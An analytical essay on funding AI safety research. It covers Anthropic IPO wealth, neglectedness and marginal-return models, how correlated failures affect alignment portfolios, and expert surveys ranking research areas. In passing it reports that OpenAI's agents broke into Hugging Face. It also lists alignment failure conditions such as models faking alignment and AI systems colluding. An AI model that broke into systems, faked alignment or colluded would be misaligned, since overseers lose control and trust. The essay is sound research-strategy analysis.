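The paper value rose by about $80 billion in the eight days between the last two rows. The record price is also close to a trigger for more giving. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the value rises 50% above a baseline. The first threshold is reportedly a price of about $124.50.

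Very little of this money is available yet. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait a year. Their pledges aren't legally binding, and the company describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for making grants. Employees who put shares into a donor-advised fund get the tax deduction immediately and can choose charities later, with no deadline for paying anything out.

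The gifts that Anthropic has announced so far go mostly to other causes. It has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million for research and other work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits to help them use AI. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Canelakes classes it as policy spending rather than charity, but a field map that includes advocacy should count it.

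Some of the expected wealth affected funders' plans before anyone received it. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to be available for that kind of work in future. Around the same time, Berger said his organisation might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster.

### If the shares fall

A safety charity that relies on AI wealth can lose its income for reasons unrelated to its work. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price during a wider sell-off in technology stocks, as investors questioned whether the big AI companies would make the profits Wall Street expected. If the fall had lasted, donors would have had less to give, even though the risks from AI would not have changed.

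A charity funded by both the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving is less diversified than it looks, because the wealth behind each includes a stake in an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple have moved that stake into a non-profit. The two organisations account for $1.25 billion of the $1.78 billion expected in 2026, or 70%. That share overstates the exposure to AI companies, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and has other assets.

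Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. One grant doesn't prove a general dependence, and a drop in share price doesn't affect money already paid. Organisations that hire now based on grants they expect in 2027 or 2028 are at greater risk.

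FTX is the obvious precedent. In 2022 people left paid jobs to start safety projects because the Future Fund had made money plentiful. A few months later, more applicants were competing for roughly the amount that had been available before the fund. Anthropic has real revenue, and it would take much more than a week of falling share prices to make it collapse. But even without a collapse, a charity can get into trouble if its budget grows faster than its donors' willingness to sell shares.

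The pledges are large enough to give the field some protection against a fall in the share price. Suppose donors pay out 5% of the fund, the employee pledges and the match each year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. This would come to about $600 million a year at the November low and about $1 billion at the December record, both more than the bulletin's total for 2025. The 5% and the tenth are invented for this example, and if only a hundredth of the payout went to AI safety, the share price would hardly matter to the field. Funders can also sell shares when the restrictions end, move the proceeds into safer assets and commit grants for several years. Whether they should spend quickly instead depends on AI timelines.

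A fall in valuations could come at a bad time for safety, depending on its cause. If AI progress stalled, the field might need less money. But if an accident frightened customers away, governments and the public would want more independent research just as the field's donors became poorer.

Anthropic's new donors also have a conflict of interest, which gets worse as the share price rises. A group that campaigns for strict limits on AI development would be asking them for money even though its success might shrink their fortunes. Critics expect these donors to favour technical research, which fits the company's own approach, over campaigns to slow the industry down. The $40 million for Public First Action is some evidence against a blanket refusal to fund advocacy, but supporting safeguards is very different from funding a campaign to stop building more powerful models.

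## Does neglect show where the next dollar should go?

A donor who knows roughly how much money each area of AI safety gets still has to decide whether a small total is a reason to give. The usual argument that it is relies on a formula for comparing problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours quantified it with help from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The good that one more dollar would do is hard to estimate directly, so the formula splits it into three quantities.

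### Three factors and their units

*Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic of the framework, sets out the definitions with their units.

| Factor | Units |
|---|---|
| Importance (80,000 Hours calls it scale) | Good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability (or solvability) | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

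When you multiply the three fractions, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each is on the bottom of one fraction and the top of another. That leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percent solved. People spend $5 million a year on it, and a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.02% of the problem. One more dollar is a 0.00002% increase, so it would do 10 × 0.02 × 0.00002 = 0.000004 units of good, or 4 units per million dollars.

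Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. 80,000 Hours switched from scoring it qualitatively to asking what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the harm where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the terms that cancel add nothing to the calculation, since any other quantity that cancels would give the same answer. That is true of the algebra, but a donor who can't look up how much good a dollar does can still find out roughly how much people spend on a problem.

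The essay's better objection is that the neglectedness factor depends on other people's gifts. Giving $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 raises its resources by 0.1%, while giving $200 to one that has received $1 million raises them by only 0.02%. This is a reason to prefer the smaller charity only if extra money achieves less as funding grows, which the formula alone doesn't show.

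### Why the next dollar might be worth k/x

80,000 Hours thinks returns diminish, most likely logarithmically. If so, the value of the work in an area is V = k ln x, where x is total spending and k is a constant for that area. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, dV/dx = k/x. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same result with k written as importance times tractability, which makes neglectedness 1/x.

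Suppose a crowded area gets $100 million a year and a small one gets $5 million. If both have the same k, the next dollar does 20 times as much good in the small area. A gift of $500,000 does about 19 times as much good there, and a gift of $20 million does about nine times as much. The next dollar does more good in the small area unless its k is less than a twentieth of the crowded area's. If its k were half the crowded area's, the next dollar would do more good in the small area until that area's budget reached $50 million.

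The logarithm has a theoretical justification. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagined a field of many separate problems whose costs range over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits don't depend much on cost. For example, ten problems might cost $1 million each, ten $10 million each and ten $100 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, but each batch does about the same amount of good.

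He got a similar pattern whether researchers picked the best problems first, picked the easiest first or worked on everything at once, though it was least exact in the last case. If returns were logarithmic, the value of the next unit of spending would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, it fell by a factor of only about 1.4.

In *Part 4* of the same series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cited drug development as evidence. Spending has grown exponentially while the number of newly approved American drugs has grown roughly linearly, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic, though he admitted that other causes may be involved. He also mentioned a study of scientific fields that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones.

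The square root matters here because AI safety is a young field. If V = k√x, the next dollar is worth k/(2√x). When one area has 20 times the funding of another, the next dollar is then worth only √20, or about 4.5, times as much in the smaller area if k is the same in both. The smaller area would be the worse buy if its k were less than about 22% of the larger area's, rather than the 5% implied by a factor of 20. The study counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress, so it is weak evidence for the square root, but it suggests that a donor shouldn't take the factor of 20 literally.

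She also needs a rough estimate of k. Cotton-Barratt showed how to get one from a field's history, using medical research as an example. If funding grows by 3% a year and research adds six months to healthy life expectancy each decade, then each 3% increase yields about 0.6 months. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress, so estimates of k depend mostly on expert judgement.

Not knowing k matters less when funding gaps are very large. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between problems, while neglectedness varies by six on 80,000 Hours' scale. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so the difference in neglect could easily outweigh the difference in tractability. Two areas within AI safety are unlikely to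 differ that much in funding, and a twentyfold funding gap between them could be smaller than their difference in tractability.

How finely a field is divided can also mislead a donor. If a mapmaker splits a $100 million area into 20 equal topics, each topic looks neglected because it gets only $5 million, even though k/x is unchanged because each topic also has a twentieth of the original k. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more pressing by defining it differently, and asks people to use the same definition for importance and neglectedness.

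### Areas that need a minimum sum

For an area with no spending at all, k/x is infinite, which can't be right. Some research needs a minimum sum before it produces anything. If an experiment needs a $2 million computing cluster, our donor's $500,000 achieves nothing unless somebody else provides the other $1.5 million. She would do better to treat the $2 million as one purchase, compare its value with that of $2 million spent elsewhere, and then find out whether other donors will join her. A new research group has a similar minimum, because it needs a leader and someone to run the office as well as researchers.

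80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at very small scales, but thinks this is more common within an organisation than across a whole problem area. It also points out that early work in an empty area is valuable as exploration, since people can learn how hard the problem is even from a failed project. It assumes that people already spend at least $1 million a year on any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, so that obscure problems don't get absurdly high scores.

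*Against neglectedness* gives another reason returns might rise. A field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which projects are easy and worthwhile, so later money can do more good than early money. Evaluations of AI models could be an example, since researchers with a trusted test can compare safety methods they previously had to argue about. But somebody still has to pay for the groundwork, and its value includes whatever it makes possible later.

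The essay also describes problems that yield almost nothing until they are completely solved, which might include eliminating a disease or designing a safe superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case with a threshold D, where spending D dollars solves the problem and spending less achieves nothing. If nobody knows D, the *expected* return can still diminish in the usual way. Suppose D is equally likely to be between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million buys a one-in-three chance of success for $9 million. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion buys the same chance for $900 million. This reasoning doesn't apply when people know the threshold, as with the $2 million cluster.

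### Areas that are empty for a reason

80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. It says ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a few institutes try to prevent ageing itself. This is partly because many scientists think prevention would be very hard, so the neglect is evidence about how tractable the problem is.

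Bad reasons for neglect are also common. Markets don't pay anyone to protect people who haven't been born yet, and voters may not care enough about them to make governments do it. Academics tend to neglect new fields and topics that fall between two disciplines. A donor who cares about future generations more than most people do should therefore expect to find good opportunities that others have neglected.

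An area that informed funders have examined and rejected is a worse prospect than one they never considered. For example, suppose half of all proposals are good, and funders accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Only 20% of the proposals they reject are good. But if the funders had no time to read the proposals, half of the unfunded ones would be good. AI safety has both rejected and unexamined projects. Large funders report that a lack of staff limits how much they give, though 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that they may have passed over a project for good reasons.

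A few phone calls can often reveal why an area has little money.

| Possible reason | What a donor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | Funders don't remember seeing a proposal, and the topic has no obvious academic home or paying customer |
| Funders looked and declined | They can give a reason, which she can check with someone who knows the subject |
| Researchers tried and gave up | There are old papers or notes, and people who left can say what went wrong |
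| The work needs a minimum sum | Several small projects stalled for lack of the same thing, such as computing power |
| The work is out of sight | Companies or governments are hiring for it but publish little |

She shouldn't take a refusal as final. A funder may decline because a project is politically awkward, or because nobody on its staff knows the subject, and neither reason is much evidence of whether the work would succeed. A funder who says "We paid for this in 2023 and the method didn't work" gives her much more information. If the answers conflict, a cheap test of the idea may be more useful than asking for more opinions.

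### What companies will pay for anyway

The spending counted in k/x should include money that will arrive later. If a company is about to put $50 million into an area that now gets $5 million, a donor should treat that area as crowded. If the company would have done the project she funds anyway, her gift mostly gets it done sooner.

Suppose an interpretability project would do 10 units of good, but there is an 80% chance that a company would do the same work anyway. The project's expected contribution is 2 units, plus the value of any head start. A multi-agent safety project worth 4 units, with a 10% chance that a company would do it anyway, would contribute 3.6. These probabilities are invented, and estimating real ones requires considering what companies would gain from the work.

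When Delaney and colleagues at IAPS counted company papers in 2024, they also considered whether each category of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it stops chatbots from insulting people, reduces outputs that the law may prohibit, and makes answers more helpful. They expected companies to keep paying for it, along with interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations.

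The team was more pessimistic about three categories. A company that publishes research on model organisms may alarm the public with stories about models it deliberately made deceptive. It may also give regulators evidence for stricter rules, and find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim if the research shows it knew about a danger. In multi-agent safety, an accident may involve several companies' systems, so nobody knows whom to blame and each company has less reason to prevent it. Companies do want their own AI agents to work well with others, though, which gives them a reason to do some of this research. Safety by design takes a long time to bring benefits and could at first produce weaker systems than current methods do.

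They expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They thought growth in control research would depend on outside researchers showing that the approach was promising. A donor who avoids every topic that companies might take up could miss the chance to make a small grant for a demonstration that leads to much larger company spending.

Evaluations are an exception for a different reason. Companies have plenty of incentive to test their models, but also to write tests their models will pass. Contractors who want to be hired again may go easy on a company too. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists might usefully fund evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them.

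The analysis has serious limits. The IAPS team left out the values of companies' leaders and staff, which may explain a lot. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, and the team suspected this might have more to do with the company's history than with general incentives. They also didn't assess which research was likely to succeed, which might do harm, or who was best placed to do the work. They said their paper wasn't enough on its own to identify good grants.

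They called their predictions tentative, and nobody seems to have checked them systematically since. Anthropic's later work on misbehaviour in staged situations suggests that the incentives against studying misaligned models aren't decisive, at least at a company unusually interested in safety. A donor in late 2026 should ask the companies about their plans rather than rely on a forecast from 2024.

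### A portfolio is not a ranking

The value of a safety method depends on which others are in use, but so far we have treated each area separately, with its own k. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) explains this dependence. Many AI developers now aim for defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, using all ten is no safer than using one, and the chance of failure is still 10%.

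Most real cases will fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated failures. If two methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of cases. Adding the second method therefore cuts the risk from 10% to 5.5%, whereas an independent one would have cut it to 1%.

A less reliable method can be the better one to fund if it fails in different cases from the methods already in use. Suppose AI companies already use a method that fails 10% of the time. A donor can fund a close relative that also fails 10% of the time, always in the same cases, or an unrelated method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first. Ranking the two by reliability favors the close relative, but it adds no protection. Adding the unrelated method lowers the chance that everything fails from 10% to 3%. A method's lack of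 funding doesn't show which kind it is, because a neglected variation on human feedback may fail for the same reasons as the well-funded version.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods, using theory and published results to work out which of seven conditions might make each one fail. The methods include training on ratings by people or AI systems, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They also include representation engineering, in which researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

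| Condition | Methods that may fail, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | 2, plus 1 unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, plus 1 unclear |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, plus 1 unclear |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 |
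| Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it | 4 |
| Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |

Training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation share six weaknesses. Training on human ratings has five of them, so using all three methods adds very little protection in this analysis. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition in which both clearly fail. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, and developers would also have to fit it into their current training. Dung and Mai think this deserves much more research.

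They describe the comparison as exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the results. Their table lists this approach as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. If the table matched the text, the count would rise to five for deception and four for collusion.

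Seven yes-or-no judgements also can't show how likely each condition is. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without acting in the world, has only one definite weakness in the table, developers' unwillingness to accept lower performance. That could easily be the most likely of the seven conditions, since a company that accepts a weaker product may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop Scientist AI.

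A funder should ask when each new method would fail, and whether the methods already in use would fail then too. Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that outside funders might ideally make different bets from the companies. A shared weakness doesn't make a method worthless, but a donor should assign that method a lower k.

### Is AI safety as a whole still neglected?

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and the main charitable funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, roughly 200 times as much. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, the field's neglectedness score has fallen from about 8 to about 3.5. If returns are logarithmic and the scaling constant k hasn't changed, the next dollar does about 1/200 as much good as it did in 2017. More money may come from the owners and employees of AI companies, which would lower the score further.

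AI safety still receives far less money than many other causes. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on global health at $300 billion, about 170 times the 2026 total for AI safety. In its more recent *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. People who think AI could cause a global catastrophe can reasonably call that neglect, but their argument depends as much on the importance of the problem as on the amount spent.

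A forecast of $1.8 billion also doesn't guarantee $1.8 billion of work. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that each grantmaker not hired usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. He expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If he is right, the field is short of people who can find and assess projects, and another donation to a large funder may just sit unspent. His remarks appear on an 80,000 Hours page meant to recruit grantmakers. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, where the page's author used to work.

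People and money can be neglected to different degrees. Someone from 80,000 Hours suggested, in a comment on *Against neglectedness*, measuring a field's effective resources as √(funding × talent). Putting this into the logarithmic model gives V = ½k ln F + ½k ln T, where F is funding and T is the number of people. One more person is then worth k/(2T), however much money there is. McAleese's head count rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, partly because he used a wider definition. On this model, an extra person in 2025 was worth a little over a third of what one was worth in 2022. Funding grew faster, with three funders giving about $80 million in 2023 and nearly $440 million in 2025, which cuts the value of an extra dollar to less than a fifth of what it was in 2023. The square root is only a suggestion, but it makes sense that a large increase in funding would reduce the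 value of donations more than the value of good researchers.

For a dollar to do as much good in 2026 as it did in 2017, k would have to be about 200 times as large. Some increase is plausible, because researchers now have powerful models to experiment on and years of groundwork to build on, but a 200-fold increase would be very hard to show. However, a donor only has to do more good than she could with the same money elsewhere, even if it does less good than it would have in 2017. A field with $1.8 billion can still contain a good project that is $500,000 short.

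## Can experts say which research is tractable?

A donor who compares research areas by k/x has to rely on expert judgement for k, so she might ask researchers to rate the areas. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) did this for IAPS, the think tank that had counted company papers the year before. The survey was meant to rank 105 areas of technical research on "AI reliability and security", a label that covers most of technical AI safety plus fairness, privacy and ethics. It did not cover governance.

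### What IAPS asked, and whom

The team took its first list of areas mainly from a 2024 review, led by Usman Anwar, of problems with language models, and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written papers that the team considered good examples of each area. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 replied, or about one in ten. Roughly half were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

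Each respondent chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas in those categories on two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, with severe harm defined as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

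The respondents made 546 assessments, so the average person assessed about ten areas and the average area got 5.2 assessments. The team left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A donor shouldn't draw conclusions from their absence. For example, methods for preventing AI from concentrating power are missing because hardly anyone rated them.

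### The ranking

For the other 76 areas, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability and called the result "promise". The highest possible score is 25. The table shows the top six and bottom five, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
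| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automated monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
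| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 73 | Protecting models from attackers who copy them through queries | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Built-in biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

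The team counts nine of the top 15 areas as being about evaluation, detection or monitoring. Every area in the category on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. Control of untrusted models came 15th, with a score of 17.

O'Brien and colleagues meant to limit their list of the 15 most promising areas to those averaging at least 4 on both questions. But two areas on the list, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.5), average below 4 on tractability. The second is also on their separate list of important problems where progress is hard. Applying the rule strictly would replace these two areas with communication protocols and alignment to several value systems at once, which ranked 16th and 19th.

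Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. The team found this encouraging, but the threshold was easy to meet because each respondent rated about ten areas in fields they had chosen themselves.

### What the wording decides

A donor with more money or more patience than the survey question assumed might want a very different list. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's internal parameters, came joint third on importance with 4.75 but only 44th on promise, because its tractability was 2.75. Protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software also scored high on importance (4.57) and lower on tractability (3.00). If respondents had been thinking of $100 million over five years and had given access control a 4 for tractability, its promise score would have been 19, enough for sixth place. The team recommends larger, longer programmes for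 this kind of security work. How much to discount slow research depends on AI timelines.

The word "measurable" probably helped evaluations, because a new test is a way of measuring something. A theorist might make real progress in two years without being able to measure it.

Severe harm is also defined so broadly that preventing an accident that kills 200 people can earn a method the same 5 for importance as preventing human extinction. More than half of the 76 areas averaged at least 4, so the importance scores do little to separate very important areas from merely important ones. An area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as promising as one that scores 10, because the scores measure agreement with a statement, not how much good the research would do.

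"Tractability" here also differs from the factor of the same name in 80,000 Hours' formula, which is progress per percentage increase in resources. The benefit of an extra $10 million depends partly on how much others already spend, so a respondent who knows the field will have accounted for neglectedness. A donor who then divided the promise score by current funding would count neglectedness twice.

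Neither question covered harm the research might do. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help people build more dangerous systems and so cancel out its safety benefits.

### How easily the order could change

Forecasting new abilities had the highest score, 21.25, which is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. Four people rated its tractability, and their ratings averaged 4.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance a neutral 3, the importance average would have been 4.5 and the score 19.13, level with the area in fifth place.

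For areas with more ratings, it is possible to estimate the sampling error, meaning how much a score might have differed with another group of similar experts. If I and T are the average ratings, s² is the variance of the individual ratings and n is their number, the standard error of the product is roughly

√(T² × s²ᵢ/nᵢ + I² × s²ₜ/nₜ).

This calculation treats the errors in the two averages as unrelated. Monitoring of AI agents had nine ratings on each question, with variances of 0.50 and 0.44, so the standard error of its score is √(4.22² × 0.50/9 + 4.67² × 0.44/9), or about 1.4. Two standard errors either side of its score of 19.7 is a range from 16.8 to 22.6. That range could put the area anywhere from first to about 17th, even though it is one of the five areas where respondents agreed most.

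The team reported the most disagreement about AI architectures designed so that people can verify their safety. This area ranked 45th with a score of 13.06. The same calculation gives a range of about 8.1 to 18.1, which corresponds to ranks from roughly tenth to 71st. The survey therefore gives ARIA, the British agency that funds this kind of research, very little reason to change its mind in either direction.

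O'Brien and colleagues warned that their results were only directional. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this kind of error to explain, but different people rated different categories, so an area's position depends partly on whether its raters were generous or strict. All four areas in the theory of deep learning had exactly three ratings, probably from the same three people, and three of those areas ranked at the bottom of the table.

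Health researchers have studied how many experts a stable ranking needs. In a procedure called CHNRI, a large group of experts scores research ideas against fixed criteria. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* recounts that reviewers often suspected a different group would have produced a different list. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) tested this in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, using scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas about newborn health. They drew 1,000 random samples of experts at each of several sizes and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Typically, 12 of the 20 matched with samples of 15 experts and 15 matched with samples of 55. Adding more experts beyond that hardly improved the match.

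Those experts answered yes-or-no questions about a different subject, so the figure of 50 may not apply exactly to AI safety. But getting 50 assessments for each of the 105 areas would mean collecting 5,250, nearly ten times as many as IAPS got. At about ten assessments per person, that would require about 510 respondents, almost as many people as the team invited.

### Agreement without scores

Another way to collect judgement is to get experts to agree on a text. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a meeting that April. The writers started from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing lists of priorities, then revised their draft over several rounds of comments until it expressed points of broad consensus.

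This avoids leaving the judgment of a whole area to three people, but it produces no scores. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a second meeting with participants from 13 countries, lists urgent research on topics as varied as cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control. A donor with $500,000 can't tell from it which to fund first. Contributors also find it easier to agree on adding a topic than on removing one, and an approach that half of them love and half think is hopeless may be left out.

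The 2026 contributors consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and say the main challenges are standards, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. That is a reason for funders not to pay for another detection method.

Multi-agent risks are prominent in both the Singapore and IAPS lists. But both teams drew on the 2024 review led by Anwar, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had chosen their topics independently.

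A Delphi study is a compromise between a survey and a consensus text. Experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Dangerous capabilities and competitive races tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and races a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%). The intervals overlap, so even a panel this size couldn't clearly separate the two risks.

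The absolute numbers are somewhat suspect. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 under current practices. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The estimates are more plausible than that figure suggests, because the risks overlap a great deal and a loss of just over $100 billion counts as catastrophic. But Saeri and colleagues describe them as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number of risks above 10% fell to five. The panel evidently thinks many risks can be reduced, but its ratings don't show which research would reduce them.

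### Whose opinions are in the average?

Experts probably favour their own areas. IAPS sought out people who had published in each area, and told them on the survey's first page that their answers would help guide funders. IAPS was in effect asking multi-agent safety researchers whether their own area should get another $10 million. The answers were anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people had rated their own work more highly.

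Researchers seem to prefer the methods of their own discipline. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of people working on AI safety and ethics, sociotechnical researchers favoured studies with human participants for investigating AI risks, and technical researchers favoured them significantly less. Both groups may be judging honestly, since people tend to enter a discipline because they believe in its methods, but a funder who consults only one discipline will still get a slanted answer.

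Self-interest can't explain the whole IAPS ranking. The people who rated control theory had chosen the category on theory and provable safety, and they still gave control theory 2.6 for tractability. Respondents were asked about every area in the category they chose, so most people rating an area probably specialised in a related one. They are less partial to the area than its specialists, but some will never have worked on it.

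Averages can also hide a disagreement about how AI will develop. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. On whether efforts against a takeover by misaligned AI should get more or fewer resources, their answers averaged a near-neutral −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, because people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more and people who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A donor should care much more about which group is right than about the average. In the IAPS survey, the tractability of verifiable architectures also averaged a near-neutral 3.33, but with a variance of 2.97. Picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give a variance of only 2, so many respondents must have answered close to one extreme or the other.

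When summit respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. This result is compatible with the IAPS ranking, because the IAPS respondents were comparing kinds of technical research with one another. For the same reason, a donor can't use the IAPS ranking to decide whether to fund technical research at all.

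A commenter on the summit survey thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. He also objected that the organisers had recommended memos about people using AI to seize power, and that this risk then came top of those respondents wanted to prioritise. The organisers accepted that some people had read the memos first, but thought he was exaggerating their influence. The commenter also found the question ambiguous, since some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one, where more for one cause means less for another.

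The health researchers considered this problem when they designed their method. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, another paper in Yoshida's series, lists independence among the conditions for useful collective judgement, meaning that participants shouldn't be influenced by one another's opinions. Shared reading weakens independence, and a consensus meeting deliberately removes it. People may well learn from the discussion, but 59 answers given after a shared reading list contain less information than the same number of independent answers.

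### Asking better questions

Some of these faults would be easy to fix. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents to state their own research areas, so that analysts can compare insiders' ratings with everyone else's. A future team could also report results separately for people with short and long timelines, and ask about several budgets instead of one. It could publish the uncertainty next to each score, as *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* did with ratings from 42 experts. That paper also compared its list with ChatGPT's and took the similarity as support, but this is weak evidence because a language model learns from much the same literature that experts read.

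Experts can't rate an approach that is missing from a fixed list. IAPS respondents suggested 16 directions that the team had missed, and in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally doubted that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. A longer list might not help, because the same experts would be spread across more areas. One solution is to gather suggestions first and then have a larger group rate a shortlist.

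For CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a panel of 15 alignment researchers answered the same questions as forum readers, and the organisers plan to publish a comparison. Because the panel is so small, donors should pay attention only to large differences between the two groups.

### Comparing a ranking with what happened

The best test of expert judgement would be to compare an old ranking with what the research later achieved. None of the AI safety surveys described above does this. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether a ranking would be stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, since 50 experts can reliably make the same mistake. The team points out that there is no "gold standard" for opinions about future outcomes, though they are somewhat reassured by research on prediction markets, where groups often forecast better than individuals.

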